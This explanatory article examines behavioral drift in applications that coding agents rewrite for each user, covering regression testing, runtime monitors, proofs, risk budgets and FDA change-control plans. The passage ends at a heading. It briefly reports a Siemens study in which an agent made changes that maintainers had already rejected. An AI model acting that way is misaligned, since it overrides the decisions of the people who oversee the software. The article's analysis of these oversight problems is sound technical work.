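# Behavioral drift in applications that rewrite themselves for each user

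## What it means for an application to rewrite itself for each user

An application that rewrites itself for each user is a program whose source code changes after release, at the request of the person who uses it. The user describes a change in ordinary language, and a coding agent alters the code. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and, where permitted, runs tools and tests. After some months, two people who started with the same product may be running programs that show, store and do different things. The organization that makes and maintains the shared product is called the host. It continues to issue new versions for everybody, called upstream releases, which every altered copy has to incorporate somehow.

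Most software is a single program that a company gives to everyone, along with a page of settings. In *Malleable software*, an essay from the research lab Ink & Switch, Litt, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) explain why this frustrates people and why the older remedies are limited. Settings cover only the choices developers anticipated. Plugins can change only the parts of a program that its developers have opened to them, and most applications have no plugin system. Users can also modify a program without its maker's permission, but such modifications are tedious to build and tend to break when the program changes. Open-source software comes with its code, but even changing a button's color may require a skilled programmer to set up a development environment and learn an unfamiliar codebase. The essay calls for "malleable software", an ecosystem in which anyone can adapt their tools with minimal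 friction.

Coding agents remove much of the labor in that last example, but Litt and colleagues doubted that better code generation would be enough. They compared an AI coding assistant in today's software market to a talented sous chef in a food court, who has little to cook with because every dish arrives finished. Someone still has to decide which code a user's agent may access and what happens to the user's changes when the developer releases the next version.

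### Who writes the change, and where it lives

Vendors use phrases like "self-evolving software" for quite different things. The blog post *Self-evolving SaaS builds half a factory* (Vonk, 2026) usefully distinguishes four arrangements by who writes the functionality and where it ends up.

With settings and feature flags, the host's programmers write all the code and each customer gets a selection of it, so screens may differ from one customer to the next. A feature flag is a switch that turns a piece of code on or off for chosen users without a new release.

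With generated configuration, a model writes settings, workflows or screens for an application without changing the application's own code. Vonk places the startup Vendo in this category. Y Combinator (2026), the startup investor, lists Vendo as a layer that lets users build features on top of an existing product through its API, the set of commands that a program offers to other programs. Citing the company's launch post, Vonk adds that the agent gets only the access that the logged-in user already has and never touches the source code. Qiu, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter limit in *Interface Quilt*, where agents explored an application only through its screen and then generated a new interface to lay over it. Because the underlying application stays the same, removing the layer restores the old program, but it doesn't restore any data that the user altered through the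 layer.

A model can also write a separate application. In *Vibe cloning all the things*, Santo (2026) describes wanting different keyboard shortcuts in LosslessCut, an open-source video editor. Santo had an agent build a new program with only the few functions Santo used, rather than make a fork, which is a copy of the source code to edit independently. The new program was finished after fifteen minutes of adjustments. Nobody else maintains it, so it won't conflict with outside releases, but it also won't receive improvements made to LosslessCut.

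Only the remaining arrangement raises the full problem of drift. In it, a model edits the source code of a product that someone else continues to maintain. Crawshaw (2026), in *Devtools must be open source*, gives two prompts that are enough to set this up. The first tells an agent to download a program's source, build it, make all future changes there and record the reason for each. The second schedules a nightly job in which the agent fetches the maker's latest changes, reapplies the user's own on top, checks that the program works and installs it in place of the old version. Vonk would class a customer's fork as a separate application, but a fork that takes in upstream releases every night is different because two parties keep writing the same program and their work has to fit together each time.

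### A calendar after ten requests

Suppose a host sells a calendar application and lets each user's coding agent edit the application's source code. One user, a physiotherapist who treats patients at home and sometimes travels with a sports team, makes ten requests over six months.

| No. | Month | Request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January | Show travel time between appointments as a gray block |
| 2 | January | Color appointments by patient |
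| 3 | February | Warn me when travel time makes two appointments overlap |
| 4 | February | Send each patient a reminder the day before |
| 5 | March | Hide canceled appointments |
| 6 | March | Let me repeat an appointment every ten working days |
| 7 | April | Record what each patient owes |
| 8 | April | Send invoices from the calendar |
| 9 | May | Remove the panel that advertises the host's paid video meetings |
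| 10 | June | Show appointments in the local time of the place where they happen |

An adaptation is any change the agent makes to the code in response to a request. A variant is the program the physiotherapist runs after one or more adaptations. The baseline is the release installed in January, before any adaptations. It is fixed, so anyone can compare the variant's behavior with it. Qiu and colleagues use "baseline" in much the same way, for an application as its developers shipped it.

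Behavioral drift is a growing difference between what the variant does and what its host and user intend it to do. A difference from the baseline is not in itself a fault. For example, the variant has gray travel blocks that the January release lacks, and both the host and the physiotherapist are glad to have them.

To support the new repeat pattern in request 6, the agent changes the calendar to store every repeating appointment as one rule instead of a separate entry for each date. The reminder code from February looks only for separate entries, so patients with weekly appointments stop getting reminders. This is a regression, a failure of behavior that worked before a change. The host's own tests would miss it because the January release sent no reminders and its tests don't cover them. Any list of things to check therefore has to grow as the variant gains features.

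A developer needs to compare each new version with the one just before it and with a fixed baseline. The first comparison reveals lost reminders, and the second reveals small losses that add up over many changes. Suppose each adaptation makes the calendar open 5 percent more slowly, and the host allows a slowdown of 5 percent. All ten changes pass when each is compared with the preceding version, but the calendar ends up taking 63 percent longer to open than it did in the January release, since 1.05 multiplied by itself ten times is about 1.63.

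### How a variant drifts

Lost reminders are the simplest kind of drift, in which earlier behavior breaks. Even this is hard to guard against when every user has a different program. In *Automated Functional Testing for Malleable Mobile Application Driven from User Intent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that the vendor of a mobile app keep its code private, have a model build a customized version for each user who asks, and test that version before delivery. They list efficient regression testing across large numbers of individual versions as an open problem.

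Requests 7 and 8 cause a different kind of problem. The calendar records debts and sends invoices exactly as the physiotherapist wished, but this goes beyond the application's intended purpose. Its host planned the backups, access rules and support desk for a calendar, and the variant now holds a small business's accounts. Neither request seems extreme compared with the one before it, so a reviewer who sees them one at a time may approve both.

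Meanwhile the code may become harder to change safely. By June the overlap warning, the reminders and the invoices each have their own code for calculating an appointment's date, because the agent wrote them in different months and never combined them. Request 10 requires all three to account for time zones. The agent corrects the warning and the reminders but overlooks the invoices, so an evening treatment abroad is billed under the wrong day. Until then the duplication had changed nothing the user could see, but it had made such a mistake more likely.

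Finally, the variant diverges from upstream releases. In May the host fixes a security flaw in the way the calendar reads invitations, and the same release reorganizes the storage of repeating appointments, which the physiotherapist's agent had already reorganized in March. Unless somebody reconciles the two designs, the physiotherapist must choose between the security fix and the ten-day repeat. Researchers who study families of related programs call copying a product and then altering the copy "clone-and-own", and Vonk points out that every security patch must later be applied to dozens of versions that no longer match. Support also becomes harder, because a colleague whose screen looks different cannot help and the manual no longer describes the user's version.

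### Whose intention counts

The host and the user want the same thing from the reminders, and a test can record it. In request 9 they disagree, because the host put the advertising panel there on purpose and the physiotherapist wants it gone. If the agent removes the panel, the variant drifts from the host's intention toward the user's. If the agent refuses, the variant stays in line with the host's intention but not the user's. More testing will not resolve this, because the host and the user disagree about what the test should require.

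This conflict between users and software makers is old. Litt and colleagues give the example of ad blockers, browser extensions that modify websites in the user's interest and against the maker's will. When users can have an application's source edited, the conflict arises within the product itself, and the host may be running the agent that makes the edits. The conflict isn't always about money. *User-Guided Evolution* (Dong, Tinnes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers at Siemens opened an e-mail client to such edits, the agent made two changes that the client's maintainers had already rejected. A measurement of drift therefore means little until someone has written down which behavior the host controls and which the user may change.

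### Where the idea stands in late 2026

The clearest released example is NanoClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people install on their own machines. Its creator explains in *NanoClaw has no features (and that's a good thing)* (Cohen, 2026) that it ships without connections to services such as Telegram and Gmail. To add one, a user runs a "skill", a set of written instructions with some reference code. A coding agent then merges the new code into that user's copy and resolves any conflicts with changes made by earlier skills, so each copy becomes unique by design. NanoClaw's *Customize* page describes a general skill for requests that no existing skill covers. The agent works out what the user wants, then plans, implements and tests the change, asking for confirmation at each step. Users can run this skill repeatedly, much as the physiotherapist does. The same page promises that adding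 Telegram will not break an existing WhatsApp setup, but it gives no regression test results.

NanoClaw's makers write in its update instructions, "Your NanoClaw fork drifts from upstream as you customize it." Elsewhere in the documentation, they warn that in most projects every update after a code edit turns into a ["merge fight"]. They now offer a migration tool that records a user's customizations and reproduces them on a fresh copy of the latest release.

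Vonk looked for a product in which a feature that works well for one customer is added to the version everyone shares, and found none. NanoClaw comes close. A user who has built a Spotify connection can contribute it as a skill, which other people's agents then use to build their own versions. Because the skill is a set of instructions, these versions may differ slightly, and a mistake corrected in one stays in the others until somebody updates them.

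Companies with paying customers have mostly been more cautious. Siemens is running internal pilots. Vendo doesn't change the host product's source code, and Yousef (2026), one of its founders, describes what users make with it as personal "micro-apps" on top of that product. In its summer 2026 call for startups, Y Combinator asked for interfaces that reshape themselves around each user. According to Vonk, the partner who wrote that passage left open whether developers would have to ship their source code and whether users should be able to change anything beneath the interface. So the practice exists, chiefly among people already comfortable with coding tools. The makers' pages describe how these products are supposed to work but don't report how often a variant goes wrong.

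### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A host that wanted to know what would happen to the physiotherapist's calendar could use several kinds of research, each suited to different questions. Theory can prove that a property survives every permitted change as long as certain assumptions hold, but someone must check separately whether a real calendar meets them. A working prototype shows whether the thing can be built and often reveals unforeseen obstacles. It usually covers one application and a few dozen requests, which is too few to estimate how often a rare failure occurs.

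Researchers use controlled experiments to study cause and effect. They can give several agents the same sequence of requests and count what still works at the end, but no actual user made those requests, and the experiment compresses months of use into hours. Observing deployed systems captures real users and real consequences, but many things change at once, and a calendar may have slowed down because of the network. Systems research on undo examines what a host can restore after a change goes wrong. The host can quickly restore February's reminder code, but it cannot recall an invoice that a patient has already paid. Incident reports show that a particular failure is possible, and good ones show the steps that led to it. They cannot show how often it happens, because nobody writes reports about months when nothing went wrong.

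## Theory: what research on self-adaptive systems can guarantee

Self-adaptive systems, which are programs that change themselves while running, existed long before language models could write code. Most of them make modest changes, such as starting another server when a website gets busy, so engineers can sometimes prove things about those changes in advance. This research therefore gives a good idea of what a host would need to know before guaranteeing anything about a variant.

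A self-adaptive system has two parts. The survey and research roadmap *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls them the managed system and the managing system. The managed system does the work that users care about, and the managing system observes it and adjusts it to meet its goals. On a website, the managed system delivers pages and the managing system controls how many servers deliver them. In the physiotherapist's calendar, the managed system is the variant, and the managing system is the coding agent together with any tests and approvals the host has put around it.

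### From autonomic computing to Rainbow

IBM promoted the idea in the early 2000s as "autonomic computing", after the part of the nervous system that regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort. Kephart and Chess, two IBM researchers, argued in 2003 that computer installations were becoming too complex for administrators to tune by hand. They proposed that people set the goals and the systems configure, optimize, repair and protect themselves. In their design, a software manager repeats four steps (monitor, analyze, plan, execute) using shared knowledge. Researchers still call this loop MAPE-K, from the initials.

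Rainbow, a framework that Garlan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published in 2004, made much of the manager reusable. Programmers had usually written adaptation code as timeouts and error handlers scattered through an application. Rainbow keeps the manager outside the application and gives it a model of the architecture, a graph of components and connections with properties such as load and response time. Probes measure the running system, and gauges convert the measurements into properties of the model. If a property breaks a constraint, Rainbow selects a strategy that an engineer wrote beforehand, and effectors carry it out. Garlan's group later tested Rainbow on a news site that could add servers or replace images and video with text.

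### One turn of the loop

A small version of that site, with invented numbers, shows where the guarantees come from. The site has up to four servers and can deliver full pages or text-only pages, which makes eight configurations. Requests arrive at λ per second, spread evenly over n servers, and each server can complete μ requests per second. In the simplest queueing model, which assumes independent random arrivals and exponentially distributed service times, the mean response time in seconds is

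T = 1 / (μ − λ/n)

as long as λ/n is smaller than μ. Otherwise the queue grows without limit. Let μ be 20 for full pages and 50 for text. The host wants a mean response time of at most a quarter of a second, so μ − λ/n must be at least 4, and each server can take 16 requests per second with full pages or 46 with text.

| Servers | Highest load with full pages (requests per second) | Highest load with text only |
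|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 46 |
| 2 | 32 | 92 |
| 3 | 48 | 138 |
| 4 | 64 | 184 |

**Monitor.** Two servers are delivering full pages to 28 requests per second when a big story breaks. The monitor records a jump to 60.

**Analyze.** Each server now receives 30 requests per second and can complete 20. The system no longer meets its goal, and the queue grows by 20 requests every second.

**Plan.** Four configurations can handle this load: four servers with full pages, or two, three or four servers with text-only pages. The host prefers full pages, so the planner's target is four servers with full pages. But new servers take two minutes to start, and by then 2,400 requests would be waiting. So the planner first switches to text-only pages, then starts two servers, and restores the images once those servers are running.

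**Execute.** The manager issues these commands in order and confirms that each has worked before it issues the next.

**Knowledge.** All steps share a store of the table, the formula, the host's preference and the current configuration. If measured response times differ from the predictions, the manager can correct μ.

The host can now guarantee that, for any steady load up to 184 requests per second, at least one configuration meets the goal and the manager can find it. This is possible because an engineer could list every configuration, a formula predicts how each one behaves, and the manager can check the goal before it switches. The manager can check the intermediate stages too, since they are also in the table. But the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If readers arrive in sudden bursts, or text pages take twice as long as the engineer measured, the real response time may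 exceed a quarter of a second even though the table allows the load.

### Replacing a component while the program runs

Starting a new server does not affect the ones already running. Replacing a component that others are using is harder, because they may be in the middle of exchanging messages with it. Kramer and Magee's *The Evolving Philosophers Problem* (1990) gives a condition for replacing it safely. The paper describes a program as a set of nodes that carry out transactions. A transaction is an exchange of messages that one node starts and that ends within a bounded time.

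A node is passive if it has no unfinished transaction of its own and will not start one, though it still answers other nodes. It is quiescent if it is also not currently answering another node, and no other node has started, or will start, a transaction that needs it. At that point the node's stored data is consistent and will not change, so the manager can replace the node. To reach this state, the manager has to make the node passive, along with every node that might start a transaction that needs it. The wait is finite because every transaction ends, but none of those nodes can start new transactions of their own in the meantime.

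If the physiotherapist's agent had swapped the calendar's storage component in March while the reminder job was reading the list, the job might have read some appointments in the old form and missed others. Waiting for quiescence, Kramer and Magee's condition for safe replacement, prevents that, but patients with weekly appointments still lose their reminders. The condition covers only the swap itself, and someone still has to choose the right new component.

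Gupta, Jalote and Barua proved in 1996 that no algorithm can determine, for all programs and all updates, whether a program updated while running will eventually reach a state that the new version could have reached by itself. They also gave restrictions under which it will.

### What changes when a language model writes the code

If the calendar's host had written ten optional features that could each be on or off, a computer could test all 1,024 (2^10) configurations before release. But the physiotherapist's requests are not choices from a fixed list. An agent could satisfy "let me repeat an appointment every ten working days" with any number of different programs, and nobody can examine them all beforehand, so the code can only be checked after the agent writes it.

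By then there is also no model of the new component. Suppose an agent rewrites the news site's text page so that it queries the database once for every headline, and μ falls from 50 to 15. A planner still using 50 would send 60 requests per second to two servers that can now complete only 30 together. A trial run could reveal the slowdown, because speed is easy to measure. But before anyone can measure whether each patient gets the right reminder, someone has to describe what the right reminder is.

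If the agent writes its own tests, they may share the code's mistake. An agent that takes "working days" to mean Monday to Friday and forgets public holidays will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding, and the test will pass. Asking a model to review the result helps less than one might hope, because language models gave higher scores to their own outputs in research cited by Li and colleagues.

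The roadmap draws on leading conferences in artificial intelligence, software engineering, human-computer interaction and robotics, because specialist venues on self-adaptation had published little about generative models. Most of the work it covers would help with one step of the existing loop. For example, language models can turn messy logs into structured data for the monitor, or translate a plain-language description into a formal model that an established checker then analyzes. The checker's guarantees still hold if the translation is correct. In one study of logs, a model scored only 0.412 out of 1 at detecting anomalies, but six experts rated the usefulness and readability of its explanations at 4.42 out of 5. A host should not treat a convincing explanation as evidence that the monitor has noticed the right problem.

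Li and colleagues found little research in their own field on self-evolution, their term for software gaining new functions after release. They suggest that a team of agents could take on the roles in a development process, from requirements to testing, or that an agent could accumulate skills and bring in new components as it needs them. They see a mismatch in both cases, because agents usually describe what they have learned in ordinary language, while managing systems reason with formal models. Each new skill would need a formal description, and sometimes the modeling language would have to be extended. The model is again missing, and a more capable coding agent does not by itself supply it.

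For testing at run time, they found only one study directly connected with self-adaptive systems, which presents Ceprot, a tool that identifies tests made obsolete by a code change and updates them. This would be useful for a host with thousands of variants, but the tool could mistake a test that has caught a real fault for an obsolete one. If the physiotherapist had had a test for reminders, its failure in March would have given warning of the problem, unless such a tool had judged the test obsolete and updated it.

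Another difficulty is handling goals that change while the system runs. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Weyns and colleagues, 2024), an earlier review by the same six researchers, reports that the field regards this as an open challenge. The calendar faces it with every request, since a request by definition changes the goal, whereas the news site's goal stays at a quarter of a second whatever the load.

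### Systems that write their own code

In *Toward architecting self-coding information systems*, Falcão, Elberzhager and Vaidhyanathan (2026) propose treating software that generates its own code as a separate class. They define a self-coding information system as one that generates the source code of at least one of its subsystems and uses that code at run time, either to provide a function or to improve a quality such as compatibility. They distinguish this from IBM's vision, in which systems would modify themselves by applying patches, and from a 2008 research roadmap that covered weaving code into a running program but not generating it.

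Falcão and colleagues start from an experiment on making systems exchange data. When a system received data in an unfamiliar format, a language model wrote a converter, which the system immediately cleaned, compiled, deployed, tested and used. The approach suits this task because the target format is known in advance, so the converter can be tested against it. Falcão and colleagues therefore imagine engineers building agents for a specific class of functions. The calendar host's task is harder because its agent has to accept whatever the user asks for.

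The proposal, an extended abstract, sets out a research program and offers no method of guaranteeing correctness. It lists reliability as the first research topic, because solutions built on generative models often work but lack what Falcão and colleagues call the "missing last step". They also expect the generated code to be harder to understand, which matters because human developers will keep changing the same system. A host application's programmers face the same problem, since their upstream releases must fit code they have never seen.

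### Monitors that enforce fixed rules

One alternative to predicting the new code's behavior is to restrict what it can do. A run-time monitor sits between the program and something the program can affect, such as outgoing mail or a database, and checks each action against a rule. For example, the calendar's host might limit reminders to one per patient per day, or forbid any adaptation from permanently deleting an invoice. This works regardless of how the agent wrote the code, as long as every relevant action passes through the monitor and the agent has no permission to edit or bypass it.

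Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. These are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", where a violation occurs at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can undo it. For example, the monitor can block a second reminder on the same day. It can't enforce "every patient eventually gets a reminder", because however long it waits, the reminder might still come.

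With a deadline, such as six in the evening, the monitor can detect that a reminder has not gone out, but stopping the calendar will not send it, so the host needs a fallback. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes an arrangement for control systems in which a simple, well-understood controller takes over when a more sophisticated one approaches the limits of safe operation. The calendar could similarly keep February's reminder code and run it whenever the new code misses the deadline.

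The March adaptation broke February's reminder code, and a monitor that reads the same list would not detect that a reminder was due. The host could require every adaptation to preserve one fixed way of looking up tomorrow's appointments, but then it would have to check that each adaptation does so. Monitors are more reliable where the agent does not control the format of an action, as with a payment or an e-mail leaving the system. They suit the host's permanent rules, including those parts of an adaptation envelope (the host's statement of which changes it allows) that concern actions rather than code. They cannot determine whether a new feature does what the user asked for.

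### Proofs redone for each change

The other reply is to prove something about each new version before it runs. In a machine-checked proof, a small program called a proof checker verifies every logical step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this suits language models very well because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. Nobody needs to trust the agent that wrote the proof, which partly solves the problem of code and tests coming from the same source.

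Until recently, formal verification took too much labor for ordinary software. In *The proof is in the spec*, a post on a verification company's blog, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give the example of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. A proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, but experts spent years on the specification alone. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how much the labor has fallen. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

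Those properties are precise and rather narrow. The starting point was a set of existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether anything breaks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved for 239 such entry points that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing an assertion (a check that programmers wrote into the code). The theorems concern a mathematical model of a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running under Linux on a RISC-V processor. The core of Rocq, an established proof checker, verified the proofs. The work took a few weeks, and Claude patched bugs along the way, so some of the proofs concern corrected code.

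OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs. According to the report, the model does not cover problems caused by multiple threads, by libraries loaded while the program runs, or by faulty hardware.

A host could require the same property of every variant without knowing what each user had requested, because "does not crash" means the same thing for all of them. This guarantee would be very valuable because it could, for example, rule out memory errors in the code that reads invitations from strangers. But it would not catch the lost reminders, because a reminder job that sends nothing still exits normally and so satisfies the theorem.

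To catch that, someone has to state what reminders are for. Anthropic's project also included proofs of this more demanding kind. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to its published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows the behavior of CPython, the standard implementation. The two gave matching results on 99.95 percent of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases. In both cases the specification came from outside and existed before the proof, whereas the physiotherapist's calendar has only ten sentences typed over six months to serve as a specification.

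If the agent also writes the specification, the problem of a common source returns and is harder to notice. Suppose that in February the agent proved that for every entry dated d in the appointment list, the calendar sends that patient one reminder on day d − 1, which was what the physiotherapist wanted. After the March adaptation, weekly appointments are no longer entries in the list. The agent can prove the same statement for the new version, and the checker will accept the proof, although the statement no longer covers weekly appointments.

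Tolmach and Klaus give a real example of a true but useless theorem. Researchers gave a model the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x + 2) = 51. The correct value is 45. When the model translated this claim for a proof checker, it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus also report an agent whose formal statements compiled 89.5 percent of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5 percent of the time.

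The model of a program can also differ from the program itself. When another team asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement, Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper, with little relation to Etcd's own code. This description passed every check. Anthropic's proofs are less prone to this error because they concern the compiled program itself. But a proof protects only the part of a program that it covers. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a 156-byte file that crashed lean-zip, a program whose compression and decompression code came with proofs. The file gave a false size of several exabytes, and the proofs did not cover the code that read this number.

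A proof about compiled code covers one particular program, and every adaptation produces a new program, so a host with a thousand users and ten adaptations each would need ten thousand proofs. OpenNET reports that a program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof. Whether this much work is practical depends on how much of the old proof an agent can reuse after a small edit. A monitor needs less proof work because it is small and the same for everyone, so the host can prove it correct once and keep it unchanged while the variants change.

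The host has to rely on tests for the rest of what a user wants. Tests only sample a program's behavior, so the host risks an error each time it accepts an adaptation. It therefore needs a statistical rule for how much risk to tolerate over a long series of changes.

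## Theory: how small accepted losses add up

A risk that seems negligible for one change can be large over many. Suppose each adaptation of the physiotherapist's calendar leaves all the old behavior intact with probability 0.98, independently of the others. Ten adaptations then leave it intact with probability 0.98^10, or about 0.82, and fifty with probability 0.98^50, or about 0.36. For a 95 percent chance of keeping the old behavior intact through fifty adaptations, the host would have to cut the failure rate per adaptation from one in fifty to about one in a thousand.

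The 0.98 is invented, though researchers have measured real rates by giving coding agents long series of requests. Real failures are also rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands how the calendar stores repeating appointments may make related mistakes for months. The host can still cap the total risk, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound). If each adaptation has a failure probability of 0.001, fifty adaptations carry a total risk of at most 0.05, however the failures are related. The host can also choose a risk budget, which is the total probability it will tolerate of ever accepting a bad change, and divide it among the changes.

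But first it needs a definition of what counts as bad. Many adaptations make something slightly worse without breaking it, and these losses can add up even though every change passes the host's check, as happened with the calendar's opening time.

### Bio-creep

The same problem occurs in drug trials. A company whose new drug has some other advantage, such as fewer side effects, may only need to show that it works nearly as well as the standard treatment. A trial that tests this is called a noninferiority trial, and the largest loss of effectiveness it allows is the noninferiority margin. If the new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, the next drug may be slightly worse again. Several rounds of this can lead to what researchers call bio-creep, where the latest drug is clearly worse than the original treatment even though every drug passed its trial.

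In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) argued that medical software runs a greater risk of bio-creep than drugs do, because manufacturers can change it quickly and easily. They studied diagnostic programs that a manufacturer keeps updating after approval. The manufacturer may propose any change, including a harmful one, and an automatic rule decides whether to approve it.

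An update is acceptable in their scheme if it is noninferior on every measure of quality and better on at least one. Let m_k(f) be the quality of version f on measure k, with higher values better, and let ε_k be the margin for that measure. Then the update must satisfy

m_k(new) ≥ m_k(old) − ε_k for every k, and m_k(new) > m_k(old) for at least one k.

The usual measures for a diagnostic program are sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears.

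The formula does not specify which version is "old". Feng and colleagues describe two simple policies that a regulator might choose, called Baseline and Reset. Baseline requires each update to be acceptable relative to the first approved version, while Reset compares it with the version currently in use.

Suppose the calendar has a component that recognizes appointments in patients' e-mails with 95 percent accuracy. The host sets a margin of one percentage point. An agent then updates the component twenty times to make it faster, and each update lowers accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. For simplicity, assume that the host can measure accuracy exactly.

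| Update | Accuracy (%) | Loss from previous version (points) | Loss from first version (points) | Reset | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | 93.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Accept | Reject |
| 10 | 87.0 | 0.8 | 8.0 | Accept | Reject |
| 20 | 79.0 | 0.8 | 16.0 | Accept | Reject |

Reset accepts all twenty updates because each is faster than the last and within the margin, and the calendar loses 16 points. Baseline stops the decline at the second update.

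But Baseline doesn't protect later gains. If the component had improved to 99 percent over the year, Baseline would still accept a faster update that brought it back down to 94.2. The January release also can't serve as a standard for features added later, such as the reminders.

### A budget for bad approvals

To protect both the starting level and later gains, Feng and colleagues compare each candidate with every version approved so far. They call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to any of them. Their first error-controlling policy, aACP-BAC, keeps the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time below a chosen level α. (BAC stands for "bad approval count".)

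Each candidate receives a share of α, and the shares that count toward the current window never add up to more than α. The policy tests the candidate against the oldest approved version first and moves on to the next oldest only if the candidate passes. To be approved, a bad candidate must pass the first test it ought to fail, and the chance of that is at most its share. The policy can therefore run every test at the candidate's full share instead of dividing the share among the tests. The tests use only data collected after the manufacturer proposes the candidate, so nobody can have fitted the candidate to that data.

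A share returns to the budget once its tests fall outside the window. If the window is endless, no share returns, so the shares must keep shrinking and the policy loses its ability to detect real improvements, a condition known as "alpha-death".

The second policy, aACP-BABR, lets a manufacturer increase its budget by improving its product. An approved version becomes a benchmark when tests show that it is at least as good as the previous benchmark on every measure and better on at least one. The policy limits the number of bad approvals relative to the number of benchmarks, so new benchmarks allow further attempts. If the policy counted approvals instead, a manufacturer could gain further attempts without improving anything, by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

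Feng and colleagues compared the policies in simulations, with fifty runs for each setting and a margin of five points on both sensitivity and specificity. The simple policies used a 5 percent significance level. The error-controlling ones had a budget of 0.2 and a window of 15 time steps. In one simulation, every proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated between sensitivity and specificity. In another, the proposals improved for fifteen steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement.

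| Policy | Steady decline: updates approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity / specificity (%) | Rise and fall: updates approved | Rise and fall: final sensitivity / specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 0 | 78.8 / 78.7 | 0 | 69.7 / 69.7 |
| Reset | 8.9 | 71.5 / 71.9 | 2.7 | 80.1 / 80.1 |
| Baseline | 1.2 | 77.9 / 77.8 | 42.4 | 74.9 / 74.9 |
| aACP-BAC | 1.0 | 77.8 / 78.1 | 1.9 | 79.9 / 79.9 |
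| aACP-BABR | 0.9 | 77.7 / 78.2 | 1.9 | 79.9 / 79.9 |

Reset lost about seven points on both measures during the steady decline, although a test had approved every step. In the other simulation, it did slightly better than any other policy, while Baseline approved 42 updates on average and its performance rose and fell with the quality of the proposals. A host that doesn't know which kind of proposals it will receive therefore can't rely on either simple policy. The error-controlling policies came close to the best result in both simulations.

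They do delay improvements. In a simulation where every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged over the whole period was 75.3 percent under aACP-BAC, compared with 77.1 percent under Reset and 79.0 percent when every update was approved. The final versions were almost equally good. Feng and colleagues concluded that an automatic policy cannot control errors indefinitely without greatly delaying improvements. They suggested that human experts could do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

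### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adopted an arrangement for medical devices that has some of these features. It used to approve only "locked" algorithms, so a significant update needed a new application. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), is an August 18 reissue of a December 2024 text of the same name. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the reissue.

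The plan lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It also contains a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The FDA authorizes the plan along with the device. If the manufacturer follows the protocol, it can later release a listed change without a new application, but must document the change. If a listed change misses the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer will probably have to apply again. Unlisted changes fall under the ordinary rules.

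The law behind the scheme also limits which version of a device can serve as the baseline. Many manufacturers obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the new one must match the version that existed before those changes. A modified version can become the baseline only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application, much as Feng and colleagues proposed.

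*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under such a plan. Fibresolve analyzes chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The new version had to meet the thresholds set for the original device (sensitivity above 30 percent and specificity above 80 percent), and the plan allowed a margin of ten points below the authorized version. On the same 300 patients, sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 percent and specificity from 86.6 to 88.0 percent. The confidence intervals ruled out a ten-point loss on either measure, but not a loss of about one point in sensitivity.

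Ten points is a wide margin for a program that detects 41 percent of cases. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, the detection rate could fall by nearly thirty points over three updates. The comparison with the authorized version and the absolute thresholds prevent this.

Few manufacturers use the scheme so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4 percent) had such a plan. A calendar's host would find the scheme hard to copy directly, since it can't list its users' requests beforehand. It could instead list kinds of change, such as new colors or new ways to sort appointments, and attach a test protocol to each. Requests like invoicing would still need a separate decision, because they give the program a new purpose. Similarly, the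 FDA's plans don't give blanket permission for new intended uses or autonomous learning, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a 2026 review.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

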